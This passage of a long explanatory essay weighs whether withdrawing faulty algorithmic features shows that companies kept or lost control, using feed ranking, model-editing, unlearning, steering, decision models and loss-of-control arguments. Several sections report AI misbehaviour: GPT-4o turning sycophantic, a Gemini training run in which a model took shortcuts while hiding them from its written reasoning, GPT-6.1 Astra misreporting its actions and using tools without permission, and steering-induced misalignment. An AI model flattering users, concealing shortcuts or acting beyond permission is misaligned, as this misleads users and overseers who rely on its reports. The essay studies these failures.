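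In 2021 Facebook went further and stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*, which quotes a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that people used Facebook less as a result and that the company accepted the loss. Meta's *Political Content in Feeds* (2021, later updated) dates the worldwide change to July 2022.

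Late in 2021, Zuckerberg and the board also ordered staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. This much blunter measure had unwelcome effects:

- Views of news from publishers that Facebook rated as high quality fell more than views of less trusted outlets.
- Complaints about misinformation rose.
- Donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022.
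- About 60% of US users still thought Facebook was bad for politics, the same as before.

The Washington Times (2023) reported that Meta then softened the plan. Politics still fell from 6% of feed views around the 2020 election to less than 3%, according to Social Media Today. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examined more than 5 million posts by 40 US news organizations and found that reactions fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024. Reactions rose again after Meta reversed its policy in 2025, which suggests that the algorithm was a cause, though a loss of public interest in news could have caused some of the decline.

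Meta announced that reversal in January 2025. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that it had proven "impractical to draw a red line" around political content (Engadget, *Threads and Instagram will recommend political content after all*). Google had faced a similar difficulty with Gemini and blocked all images of people, but Meta could not block all posts, so it went back to treating politics more like other subjects.

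Removing untrustworthy sources worked better as a filter than removing whole topics, but did not measurably change users' beliefs. In another experiment around the 2020 election, Meta and outside researchers spent three months removing posts by repeat sharers of untrustworthy content from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users. University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports that exposure to such content fell by about 70%. None of the ten outcomes tracked on each platform, including belief in false claims, changed measurably.

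### A legal right to switch ranking off

Under Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must let each user switch off personalized ranking. They must offer at least one version of their recommendations that is not based on profiling, the use of personal data to predict someone's interests. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) describes this version as not personalized. It does not have to be chronological or the default. Under Article 27, users must be able to reach the choice directly and easily.

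Meta offered a feed not based on profiling on Facebook and Instagram, but returned users to the profiled one whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. Its auditors at the accounting firm EY still judged the option "directly and easily accessible", according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and on October 2, 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta. The court found that having to choose repeatedly "leads to choice fatigue" (quoted in Fabbri, *Ineffective by design*, 2026).

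The court ordered Meta to remember each Dutch user's choice and to make the option easier to find, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. Meta argued that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It introduced them on January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling, though around 4% of users waited until at least mid-March. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in May, and a win could allow it to restore the old design.

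There appear to be no public figures on how many Europeans use the unprofiled feeds. In August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research into, among other questions, how often people switch. Evidence from elsewhere suggests that few do. Most platforms at the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper said that at most a few percent of users used ranking controls other than following accounts. A 2022 study of Twitter estimated that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the ranked feed. The 24% in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment is higher, but their sample included only active users who had agreed to take part.

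Low use of alternative feeds does not prove that people prefer ranking. When Meta let people choose to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did. When it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Meta also correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026). Bits of Freedom also complained that Meta's unprofiled feed lacked essential functions. The courts did not rule on this, but an inferior alternative would discourage people from switching even if they disliked profiling.

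### Why ranking stays on

Revenue is the most obvious reason platforms have kept feed ranking. Users spent most of their Facebook time in the News Feed, and advertising there and on Instagram brought in nearly all of the company's $86 billion in revenue in 2020. If people spend 20% less time on a platform, as they did on Facebook in the chronological experiment, it has to earn 25% more per hour to make the same amount. A platform that switches off ranking while its competitors keep it also risks losing users to them. Fortune (2023) reported that people in the 2020 study moved some of their time to TikTok and YouTube.

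Techdirt argues that the 2018 test undermines this explanation, because a company that cared only about profit would have switched ranking off. But a short test is poor evidence about long-term revenue. When Facebook removed some of its quality rules for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Several platforms have found that users with chronological feeds still visit less after months or years.

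A chronological feed may not always reduce engagement. In a simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), it increased engagement in about a third of the months studied. However, people in the simulation followed only accounts they had reposted the previous month, which probably made its chronological feed more appealing than a real one.

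Profit is not the only reason platforms keep ranking, since Facebook accepted lower use when it reduced political content. Chronological feeds did worse than ranked ones on several measures that critics care about, including the amount of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram and the number of abusive posts on Twitter. A company could reasonably refuse to make a chronological feed the default for these reasons, but they don't justify making the option hard to find.

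Users and publishers have also come to depend on ranking. Users can follow hundreds of accounts because software chooses what they see first, and many would have to cut their lists if it stopped. Publishers plan around the feed, and some suffered badly when Facebook merely changed its ranking weights in 2018. Traffic to Topix, a site known for local forums, fell by 53% in the first half of that year compared with the previous six months. Facebook could remove the Trending module with far less disruption because the module sent publishers few readers.

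Ranking is not technically hard to stop. Facebook and Instagram did it for three months for thousands of people, and Twitter did it for years. But withdrawal is a good general remedy only if the fallback works well enough and few others have built their habits or businesses around the feature. Stand-alone systems are easier to withdraw, especially before people rely on them.

Regulators seem to accept this distinction. On July 10, 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram breaks EU law. The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scrolling by default, but asks only that it make the ranking system "less engagement-oriented".

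## How precisely a trained model can be corrected

The Commission's request assumes that engineers can make a ranking system less focused on engagement without damaging its other functions, while anyone who calls a withdrawn feature unfixable assumes they can't. Researchers have measured how narrowly they can change a trained model, mostly using large language models, and their results depend on the kind of fault and on how strictly one defines a correction.

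### Three tests of a correction

Researchers who edit facts in language models use three tests, which *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) traces to work from 2022. These tests also suit other kinds of corrections.

1. Reliability: the model behaves correctly in the case the engineers set out to fix.
2. Generality: the correction carries over to rephrased or related cases.
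3. Locality: the model behaves as before everywhere else.

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the output of a model with parameters $\theta$ for the input $x$, and let $\theta'$ be the parameters after the correction. If the engineers want the outputs $y_1, \dots, y_N$ for the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and $u_1, \dots, u_M$ are unrelated inputs, then

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i;\theta') = y_i\right] \qquad \text{locality} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[f(u_j;\theta') = f(u_j;\theta)\right]$$

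where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Generality uses the formula for reliability, but with rephrased inputs. *LOKI* (2026), which presents a method for making many edits in a row, defines the tests in this way, and *ROSE* (2026) extends them to models that also take images.

A model can score perfectly on some of these tests and still be useless. One that answers every question with the same new name is completely reliable on that edit but has almost no locality. Leaving the model unedited gives perfect locality and no reliability. Locality also compares the model's answers with those it gave before the edit, not with the truth, so an unchanged wrong answer counts as a success.

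*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) uses the president of Mexico as an example. A model whose training data ends in 2023 will name Andrés Manuel López Obrador, but the engineers want it to name Claudia Sheinbaum, who took office in October 2024. The table lists other, harder questions.

| Question | Test | Answer the engineers want |
|---|---|---|
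| Who is the president of Mexico? | Reliability | Claudia Sheinbaum |
| Who heads Mexico's government? | Generality (rephrased) | Claudia Sheinbaum |
| In which city was Mexico's president born? | Generality (related) | Mexico City |
| Who is the president of Brazil? | Locality | The same as before |
| Who was Mexico's president in 2020? | Locality | López Obrador, as before |

An output filter that replaces López Obrador's name with Sheinbaum's would handle the first two questions and the one about Brazil. It would fail on the birthplace question, because the model would still give López Obrador's birthplace, possibly without naming him. It would also wrongly name Sheinbaum as the president in 2020.

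### What each method changes

| Method | What it changes | Use on the Mexican example |
|---|---|---|
| New training data | The examples from which engineers train a new model | Recent news articles teach the new model who is president |
| Further training | Potentially every parameter of the existing model | Engineers train it on many questions and answers about Sheinbaum |
| Output filter | Only what users see | A rule swaps one name for the other |
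| Model editing | A small number of chosen weights | Engineers alter the weights that link the office to a name |
| Unlearning | Parameters, in order to remove knowledge or an ability | The model stops naming López Obrador but does not learn who succeeded him |
| Steering | The model's internal activity while it runs | A poor fit, since steering suits general tendencies better than single facts |

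Engineers most often correct a model by training it further on new data. These corrections usually generalize best, because the data can include hundreds of variations of the case engineers want to fix. Their effects are also the least confined to the behavior being corrected. Because of entanglement, training on one behavior can shift others, so engineers then have to check for damage by comparing the old and new models on large collections of tests.

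An owner may not need to correct the model for a fact like this one. A chatbot that can search the web, or that receives current facts with each question, can give the right answer without any change to its parameters. This helps only with faults that come from missing information.

### Editing a single fact

Model editing aims to be much more local. In a simplified picture of how a language model stores facts, one layer's weight matrix $W$ turns an internal description of a subject, the vector $k$, into information about it, $Wk$. Engineers want the description of Mexico's presidency, $k_*$, to produce the new information $v_*$. The smallest change to the weights that achieves this is

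$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the edit passes the reliability test. For any other description $k$, the output moves by the same correction, $v_* - Wk_*$, multiplied by the overlap

$$s = \frac{k_*^{\top}k}{k_*^{\top}k_*}$$

If the question about who heads Mexico's government has an overlap of 0.9, it receives 90% of the correction, which is probably enough. If the question about 2020 has an overlap of 0.6, it receives 60%, and the model may now get a question wrong that it used to get right. A correction is both general and local only if the overlap is high for related cases and low for everything else. The original training determines these overlaps before the engineers make the correction.

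One remedy is to restrict the edit to directions that existing knowledge does not use, known as a null space. A protected description then has zero overlap with the edit, so its output cannot change. *LOKI* takes this approach, and *ROSE* uses a related one. The protection is only as good as the engineers' estimate of which directions are free, and protecting more knowledge leaves less room for new edits.

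Small side effects also accumulate. Suppose each edit changes one in 1,000 unrelated answers, a locality of 99.9%. If the effects are independent and no later edit happens to restore an answer, the share still unchanged after 1,000 edits is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) applied edits one after another to the same model and judged the answers under conditions closer to real use than the usual tests. The most reliable method, a variant of ordinary further training, averaged 40.5%. The other methods averaged 9.3%, which the paper calls "nearly unusable". One method, GRACE, which stores edits in a separate module, preserved unrelated knowledge well but had trouble making the intended updates.

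Those results are from February 2025, and researchers have since designed several methods for long runs of edits. They have also made the tests stricter. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), for instance, checks four general abilities before and after editing, including the ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another. An edited model could pass a locality test made of trivia questions even if its reasoning had become worse.

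Generality seems to be the hardest problem to solve. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (October 2026) reports that it "remains far from satisfactory" and gives a good reason: many different models would answer the edited question correctly, and the edit does not specify which one the engineers want. In one, Sheinbaum succeeded López Obrador, while in another she has always been president. The model that editing produces depends on biases built into the algorithm, which researchers do not understand well. Supplying more examples would narrow the possibilities but make editing more like further training.

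### Removing knowledge

Unlearning tries to make a model lose something, such as private data or instructions for making a weapon. A common approach is to continue training while rewarding the model for doing badly on the unwanted material. With $L$ as the prediction error, the engineers minimize

$$L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) - \lambda L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

A small $\lambda$ leaves much of the knowledge in place, while a large one damages related subjects. A model that has lost its knowledge of dangerous virology, for example, may also become worse at ordinary biology. Other methods train the model to refuse questions on the topic.

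*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) scores methods on effectiveness and on how much useful ability remains, which correspond roughly to reliability and locality. It also scores robustness, because an attacker can recover knowledge that seemed to be gone by phrasing questions cleverly or, with access to the parameters, by training the model a little more. Testing robustness is a demanding way to test generality, because the attacker chooses the related cases.

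The usual tests can fail to distinguish a model that has lost knowledge from one that no longer reveals it in its answers. The paper's main benchmark, WMDP, tests dangerous knowledge with four-choice questions. A model without that knowledge will score about 25%, but so will one that still has it and has learned to answer at random when it recognizes the subject. A score of 25% therefore shows that the output has changed, but doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Similarly, an empty search for "gorilla" in Google Photos doesn't show whether the model can recognize gorillas.

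Such doubts have become common. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reaches the conclusion stated in its title, and *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a more promising approach. Distillation trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. If the existing model has learned not to reveal something, its outputs contain little of it, so the new model is unlikely to learn it. The knowledge should therefore be harder to restore in the new model than in one where engineers have only suppressed it. But the owner has to train another model, so this more dependable method is less like a small correction. If the owner knows in advance what to exclude, the most direct method is still to leave it out of the training data.

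### Steering a tendency

Steering leaves the parameters alone and changes the model's internal activity as it runs. At a chosen layer, the software replaces the activity $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is a direction associated with a behavior and $\alpha$ sets the strength. To find $v$, researchers can collect examples with and without the behavior, average the activity for each set and subtract one average from the other. A negative $\alpha$ should make the behavior rarer. Steering is cheap to try and easy to undo, since setting $\alpha$ to zero restores the original model.

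Steering works well for some behaviors but is often unreliable or even counterproductive for others, according to *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), which studies the averaging method on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behavior and personality. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a direction may also work on some inputs and fail or reverse on others. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) extended the testing to 50 behaviors, from using capital letters to deceiving people, because engineers had little guidance on which ones they could steer.

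Locality is a problem too. Suppose the strength of behavior B depends on the model's activity through a vector $b$, so that it equals $b^{\top}h$. Steering toward behavior A with the direction $v_A$ then changes B by

$$b^{\top}(h + \alpha v_A) - b^{\top}h = \alpha\, b^{\top}v_A$$

Steering toward A leaves B unchanged only if $b$ and $v_A$ are at right angles. Steering toward B changes A by $\alpha\, a^{\top}v_B$, which depends on different vectors and so may have the opposite sign. For example, steering a model toward friendliness could make it more flattering, even if steering it toward flattery made it less friendly.

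*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found such asymmetries when it measured how steering each of 67 behaviors affected the others in three models. Side effects were widespread. Each model has 67 × 66 = 4,422 possible side effects, so an engineer who checks ten by hand will probably miss most of the important ones. But the side effects followed patterns. Before steering a model, the researchers could rank the likely side effects and predict whether a behavior would become stronger or weaker. Engineers can use these predictions to choose another direction or test the most threatened behaviors first.

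Some side effects are much worse than a change in tone. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* covers cases where an intervention aimed at one narrow behavior makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. The strength of the intervention also matters, because a large $\alpha$ can push the activity far from anything that occurred in training. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) examines the resulting trade-off between changing a behavior and preserving the model's abilities.

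### GPT-4o and the cost of a new signal

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that was intended to improve the model but made it sycophantic, failing the locality test in a product with hundreds of millions of users. The company first said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). It later blamed changes that together weakened the main training signal.

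An invented example shows how this can happen. A model writes an honest reply and a flattering one to a user's bad business plan, and training makes whichever reply scores higher more likely. The main signal gives the honest reply 0.80 and the flattering one 0.70. Engineers then add two new signals, such as users' ratings, both of which give the honest reply 0.50 and the flattering one 0.90. Each new signal gets a weight of 15%, taken from the main signal.

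| Reply | Main signal only | One new signal | Both new signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.800 | 0.755 | 0.710 |
| Flattering | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.760 |

The honest reply still scores higher when either new signal is added alone, but the flattering reply scores higher when both are added, so training will push the model toward flattery. The order reverses once the new signals have more than 20% of the weight. An engineer who tested the signals one at a time would have seen only a narrower gap between the two scores.

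The damage went well beyond compliments, since the model also urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI. This was not a typical result of further training. Such updates were routine, and ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major ones by then, as Willison notes.

In October 2026, Google reported a correction with a less visible side effect in the safety documents for its Gemini 4 Argon model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model's use of words related to shortcuts fell by 61%, which on its own would have looked like a successful correction. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to the safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The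 run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

### When the developer moves to the next model

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It found faults in the model before the public did, but still did not correct it for release. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task, or used outside tools, without asking permission. OpenAI said it would focus on making future models safer.

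OpenAI never released the model to users, so its decision was not a withdrawal. The decision shows that a developer can measure a fault clearly, have strong commercial reasons to remove it and still prefer to start on another model. It is weak evidence that a repair was impossible, because OpenAI expected its next models to be more capable anyway, and time spent on GPT-6.1 would have delayed them. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in the newsletter *AI #195*. Its release suggests that OpenAI could bring a model up to its standard within about two months, but not that it could change a model's honesty without changing anything else.

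### Finding the cause of a fault

Engineers could correct models more precisely if they could find the mechanism behind a fault, as a programmer finds a faulty line of code. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, have long hoped to make this possible. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of models' mechanisms. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained that the team had shifted toward work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because a complete account had proved difficult. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar move by Google DeepMind's team away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

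Both teams still look for causes. Anthropic's researchers investigate what led a model to misbehave in particular incidents, and Lindsey reports progress in translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defense. They are becoming more important because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. They can help an engineer choose a better correction and notice when a fault has become less visible but is still present, but they do not yet let anyone trace an arbitrary fault to a few weights and remove it.

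Another approach is to look for the cause in training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. In the business-plan example, it would help to know how much each signal contributed to the flattery. The researchers say such discussions have so far relied mostly on qualitative arguments.

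### Which faults engineers can correct narrowly

Engineers can correct a fault narrowly if they can specify exactly where it appears. They can block a label that few people need, rewrite an ordinary rule such as Twitter's argmax, or supply a current fact in place of an outdated one. They can also edit a single association in a model and reasonably hope that the edit works, but results from long runs of edits suggest that this method is unsuitable for maintaining a model for years.

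Developers can usually correct common faults that have a clear right answer, but not without affecting other behavior. Microsoft cut its face classifier's errors on darker-skinned women within months, and OpenAI at least removed the worst of its chatbot's flattery within days by rolling the model back. Further training can greatly reduce such faults if the owner tests the rest of the model's behavior just as thoroughly.

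The available methods do much worse with faults that have no clear boundary. Bias can persist through a proxy after a word is deleted, and suppressed knowledge can return. A tendency to deceive is even harder to correct, because training against its visible signs may teach a model to hide them. Very rare errors, such as the gorilla label, may be correctable, but confirming that they are gone takes millions of tests.

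"Unfixable" is therefore usually too strong a word. Engineers can make most known faults less frequent, and some much less so, but they generally cannot guarantee that a fault will never recur or that a correction changed nothing else. An owner can accept the lack of a guarantee in a chatbot that sometimes flatters its users, but may reasonably refuse to accept it when a single error could seriously hurt someone.

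## Whether withdrawal shows control kept or control lost

A repair is rarely guaranteed to work, so an owner who switches off a feature may have tried and failed to fix it, or may have seen no point in trying. The table compares the main cases.

| Feature | Who found the fault? | Was a fix known? | What replaced the feature? | Did it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos' gorilla label | A user | Better training data, but no proof that the error was gone | Nothing | Not by May 2023 |
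| Facebook's video topic prompts | A viewer and a former employee | A word filter would have stopped that message | Nothing | No sign of it |
| Twitter's automatic cropping | Users | Several partial fixes, which Twitter did not pursue | Whole pictures | No sign of it |
| Amazon's résumé tool | Amazon | Partly for the bias, not for the poor recommendations | Recruiters | Yes, as new systems |
| Facebook Trending | Former contractors and journalists | Yes, human editors | News from chosen publishers | A similar list appeared on Threads |
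| Google Flu Trends | Google and outside researchers | Yes, and Google used it for a season | The CDC's own reports | No |
| Gemini's images of people | Users | Not at first | Nothing | Yes, with a new model |
| Apple's news summaries | News organizations | None that Apple published | The original alerts | Yes, with a warning |
| Waymo's freeway rides | Waymo, passengers and police | A software update that did not last | Rides on city streets | Yes, then off again |
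| Feed ranking | Company researchers and outsiders | Partial fixes | Nothing, though a chronological feed exists | Companies never withdrew it |

Companies withdrew the first six features, and outsiders exposed the fault in at least four. There is no good public evidence that a company withdrew any of the six because its engineers worked hard to correct a model and failed. Amazon's tool comes closest to such a case, since its recommendations were reportedly still almost random when the company disbanded the team. All six features were also easy to do without.

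### Forty contested algorithms

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 contested systems, including Twitter's cropper and Amazon's résumé tool as well as software for policing, welfare, hospitals and schools. Owners had abandoned 24 of them, and the other 16 were still in use.

Some campaigns succeeded within days. The National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, shut down its chatbot Tessa two days after an activist posted screenshots of its harmful dieting advice. Oregon's human services department dropped a tool for screening child welfare calls two weeks after a critical Associated Press story, although it had been piloting the tool for four years. In Arkansas, people who had lost hours of home care because of an algorithm took about three years to get rid of it.

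Owners chose to end most of the 24 systems, often after trying to repair them. Consumer products were switched off faster than systems that organizations used to make decisions about people. Someone who talks to a chatbot knows it exists and can post a screenshot of a bad answer, but someone flagged by police software may never find out. Stand-alone products were also easier to drop than systems that other work relied on. These two factors are hard to separate because a chatbot is usually both a consumer product and stand-alone, while a welfare algorithm is neither.

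Some of the abandoned systems remained available elsewhere. When Palo Alto dropped the crime-forecasting software PredPol, its maker still had contracts with dozens of other US cities, many of them undisclosed. Meta took down the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days of launch but kept the model available to researchers.

The collection's figure of 24 out of 40 cannot show how often owners abandon faulty algorithms. The researchers searched incident databases and the academic literature, consulted experts, and chose cases that covered different fields and had enough public documentation. They stopped adding cases when new ones no longer revealed new themes. A fault that engineers quietly repaired would rarely have left enough documents to qualify. Abandonment was rare in the much larger repository that Chappidi and Singh searched. Johnson and colleagues counted a system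 as abandoned even if it ended in just one place, as PredPol did.

Owners who explained their decisions in public usually mentioned the harm their system had done. The researchers suspect that pressure from shareholders and financial forecasts mattered too, but such motives rarely appear in public documents.

### When a repair is worth its cost

A simple decision rule shows how an owner could sensibly withdraw a feature that engineers could probably repair. Suppose the feature brings its owner a yearly benefit $B$ and its fault does yearly harm $L$. Engineers can attempt a repair at a cost $C$, which succeeds with probability $q$ and, if it does, reduces the yearly harm to $L'$.

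| Choice | Value over one year |
|---|---|
| Keep the feature as it is | $B-L$ |
| Withdraw it | $0$ |
| Attempt a repair | $q(B-L') + (1-q)\max(0,\, B-L) - C$ |

The term $\max(0, B-L)$ covers a failed repair, after which the owner either withdraws the feature or leaves it on with its fault, whichever is better. The next table uses invented figures in millions of dollars. The fault does \$10 million of harm, or \$0.5 million after a successful repair. A repair attempt costs \$3 million and has an 80% chance of success.

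| | Minor feature ($B=2$) | Useful feature ($B=6$) | Central feature ($B=200$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | −8 | −4 | 190 |
| Withdraw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attempt a repair | −1.8 | 1.4 | 194.6 |
| Best choice | Withdraw | Repair | Repair |
| If the repair fails | Not applicable | Withdraw | Leave the flawed feature on |

The owner withdraws the minor feature even though a repair would probably work. Even a repair that was certain to work would lose money over the year, because it would cost 3 and the repaired feature would be worth only 1.5. The owner of the central feature tries a repair but leaves the feature on if the repair fails. Only the useful feature can follow the sequence people often imagine when they hear of a withdrawal, in which engineers try to correct a model, fail and give up. With these figures, that can happen only if the benefit is between 4.25 and 10.

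The better choice for the minor feature depends on how long the owner expects to keep it. Over three years, an attempted repair is worth 3 × 1.2 − 3 = 0.6, which is slightly better than withdrawal. A company that is already losing interest in a product has less reason to repair it, which may have been the case with Facebook's Trending list.

The rule also counts only the harm that the owner cares about or has to pay for. If the central feature does 250 of harm to the public and the owner bears 10 of it, the owner will still keep it on. So an owner's decision to keep a feature is poor evidence that the feature does more good than harm.

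### How much a withdrawal reveals

These incentives affect what an observer can infer from a withdrawal. Let $U$ mean that the fault is unfixable, in the sense that engineers could not have reduced it to an acceptable level, and let $F$ mean that it is fixable. If $W$ is the withdrawal, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(U \mid W) = \frac{P(W \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(W \mid U)\,P(U) + P(W \mid F)\,P(F)}$$

Suppose the observer starts out thinking that either is equally likely. The withdrawal rates in the first two rows below are illustrative guesses.

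| | Minor feature | Central feature |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of withdrawal if the fault is unfixable | 95% | 20% |
| Chance of withdrawal if the fault is fixable | 80% | 1% |
| Chance that the fault is unfixable, given a withdrawal | 54% | 95% |
| Chance that the fault is unfixable, given that the feature stays on | 20% | 45% |

Withdrawal of the minor feature raises the probability that its fault is unfixable only from 50% to 54%, since the owner would probably have withdrawn the feature even if the fault were fixable. For the central feature, the probability rises to 95%, because owners would almost never withdraw such a valuable feature if they could repair it. The 95% figure depends heavily on the guess that owners withdraw 1% of fixable central features. If they withdrew 5%, it would be 80%.

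The owner of a central feature would probably keep it on whether or not it was repaired. Facebook's decision to keep ranking its feed is therefore almost no evidence of how well its engineers can correct the ranking.

Famous withdrawals also cannot show how common unfixable faults are, because a list of withdrawn features leaves out those that were repaired and kept. The details of each case are much more informative. For example, Google had a working repair for Flu Trends before it closed the service, which is better evidence of whether the fault could be fixed than the closure itself.

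Among these cases, Waymo's freeway driving is probably the closest to a central feature that an owner had to switch off, although most of Waymo's service areas never had freeway rides. When the rides stopped for the second time, Waymo had no final fix for closed lanes. This fits the inference, but the stop was a pause, and in California a regulator ordered it.

### The case that people kept control

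In every withdrawal and pause, the feature stopped when somebody decided to stop it. No system hid, copied itself or interfered with the decision. Even feed ranking, which companies did not want to give up, stopped without trouble when they turned it off for users in experiments. A company that can switch off a feature can end the harm a fault is causing without understanding the fault, and its willingness to lose the feature may be a sign of good judgment.

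*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) supports this view by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control has levels, so someone can lose control of a minor goal and keep control of a more important one. Twitter never got its software to crop photos fairly, but its larger goal was a timeline of pictures that users accepted, and it could achieve that by showing most pictures whole. By this standard, failing to correct the cropper was a small loss of control.

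The absence of resistance is much weaker evidence of control than it seems. A photo classifier has no means of resisting, so it would have stopped whether or not people could control a more capable system. Chin and colleagues exclude foregone conclusions from their definition of control, so humanity does not control the sunrise even though the sun reliably rises. Someone does have to act to switch off a photo label, but the success of that act was nearly as certain as the sunrise.

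In their account, control also requires sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, and each of these can fail separately. The withdrawals are good evidence that the companies could decide and intervene, but not that they could sense faults, because they often learned of them from outsiders. Chin and colleagues also require enough variety in the available responses to deal with whatever gets in the way of a goal, and an owner who can only dependably switch a feature off has very little.

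Owners also rarely reviewed the decisions an abandoned system had already made. Johnson and colleagues found no sign that Amazon had rescreened rejected résumés or that Oregon had reopened closed child welfare investigations. British exam boards were an exception. They replaced their algorithm's grades within about a week, which was unusually easy because the grades were recent and teachers could supply new ones.

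The evidence therefore supports a limited version of this reading. People could still stop these systems once they knew about a fault, which is valuable, but that doesn't show they could find faults in time, correct them precisely or stop a system that acted to prevent shutdown.

### The case that people lost control

The same facts can also be read as evidence of lost control. Companies released systems whose faults they had not foreseen, learned about many of those faults from outsiders, and then switched features off instead of repairing them. They gave up a photo label and a list of trending topics but kept the feeds their business depended on. If companies and governments hand more important work to learned systems, fewer of those systems will be easy to withdraw, and past withdrawals will be a poor guide to future ones.

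David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the general problem in 1980. He argued that people can control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as adding that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, restates this as a formal dilemma in which a technology is at either an early or a late stage, and each has an undesirable consequence. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the two problems are connected because deploying a technology widely and building it into social and economic life makes its harms visible but also makes the technology harder to change.

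The decision rule can account for this problem. Suppose withdrawing a feature now harms the people who have come to rely on it by $D$, so that withdrawal has a value of $-D$ instead of 0. For the minor feature with a benefit of 2 and harm of 10, let $D$ be 12.

- Keeping the feature is worth 2 − 10 = −8.
- Withdrawing it is worth −12.
- Attempting a repair is worth 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × (−8) − 3 = −3.4.

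The owner now attempts a repair. If the repair fails, the owner leaves the feature on, although it does five times as much harm as good. Before anyone relied on the feature, the same owner would have withdrawn it at once.

Most of the withdrawn features avoided Collingridge's dilemma. Users exposed the bias in Twitter's cropper more than two and a half years after its launch, and Facebook's Trending list was over four years old when it closed, but both were still easy to remove. Discovering a problem late is dangerous mainly when dependence on the feature has grown in the meantime. The dilemma fits welfare algorithms better, because other work depended on them. It fits feed ranking only in part, since dependence is not the only reason to keep ranking on.

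*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not consider the dilemma insurmountable. According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies whose performance is less sensitive to error, and managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. A system of many small units leaves more options than a system of a few very large ones.

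For AI in areas such as finance and medicine, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly recommends independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and tested transition procedures. All of these lower $D$ in the decision rule. Amazon's recruiters were such a fallback for its résumé tool. But a fallback costs money every year, and managers who have not needed it for a long time may be tempted to cut it.

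"Lost" is also misleading in most of these cases, because it implies that the owners once had fine-grained control of their models. They had only coarse control from the beginning. When Google launched its photo app, for example, it could not have precisely corrected a single confusion between two labels. The withdrawals are evidence that the owners did not become less able to stop their systems.

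### Gradual disempowerment

A broader version of the worry about dependence concerns whole societies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over their future without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

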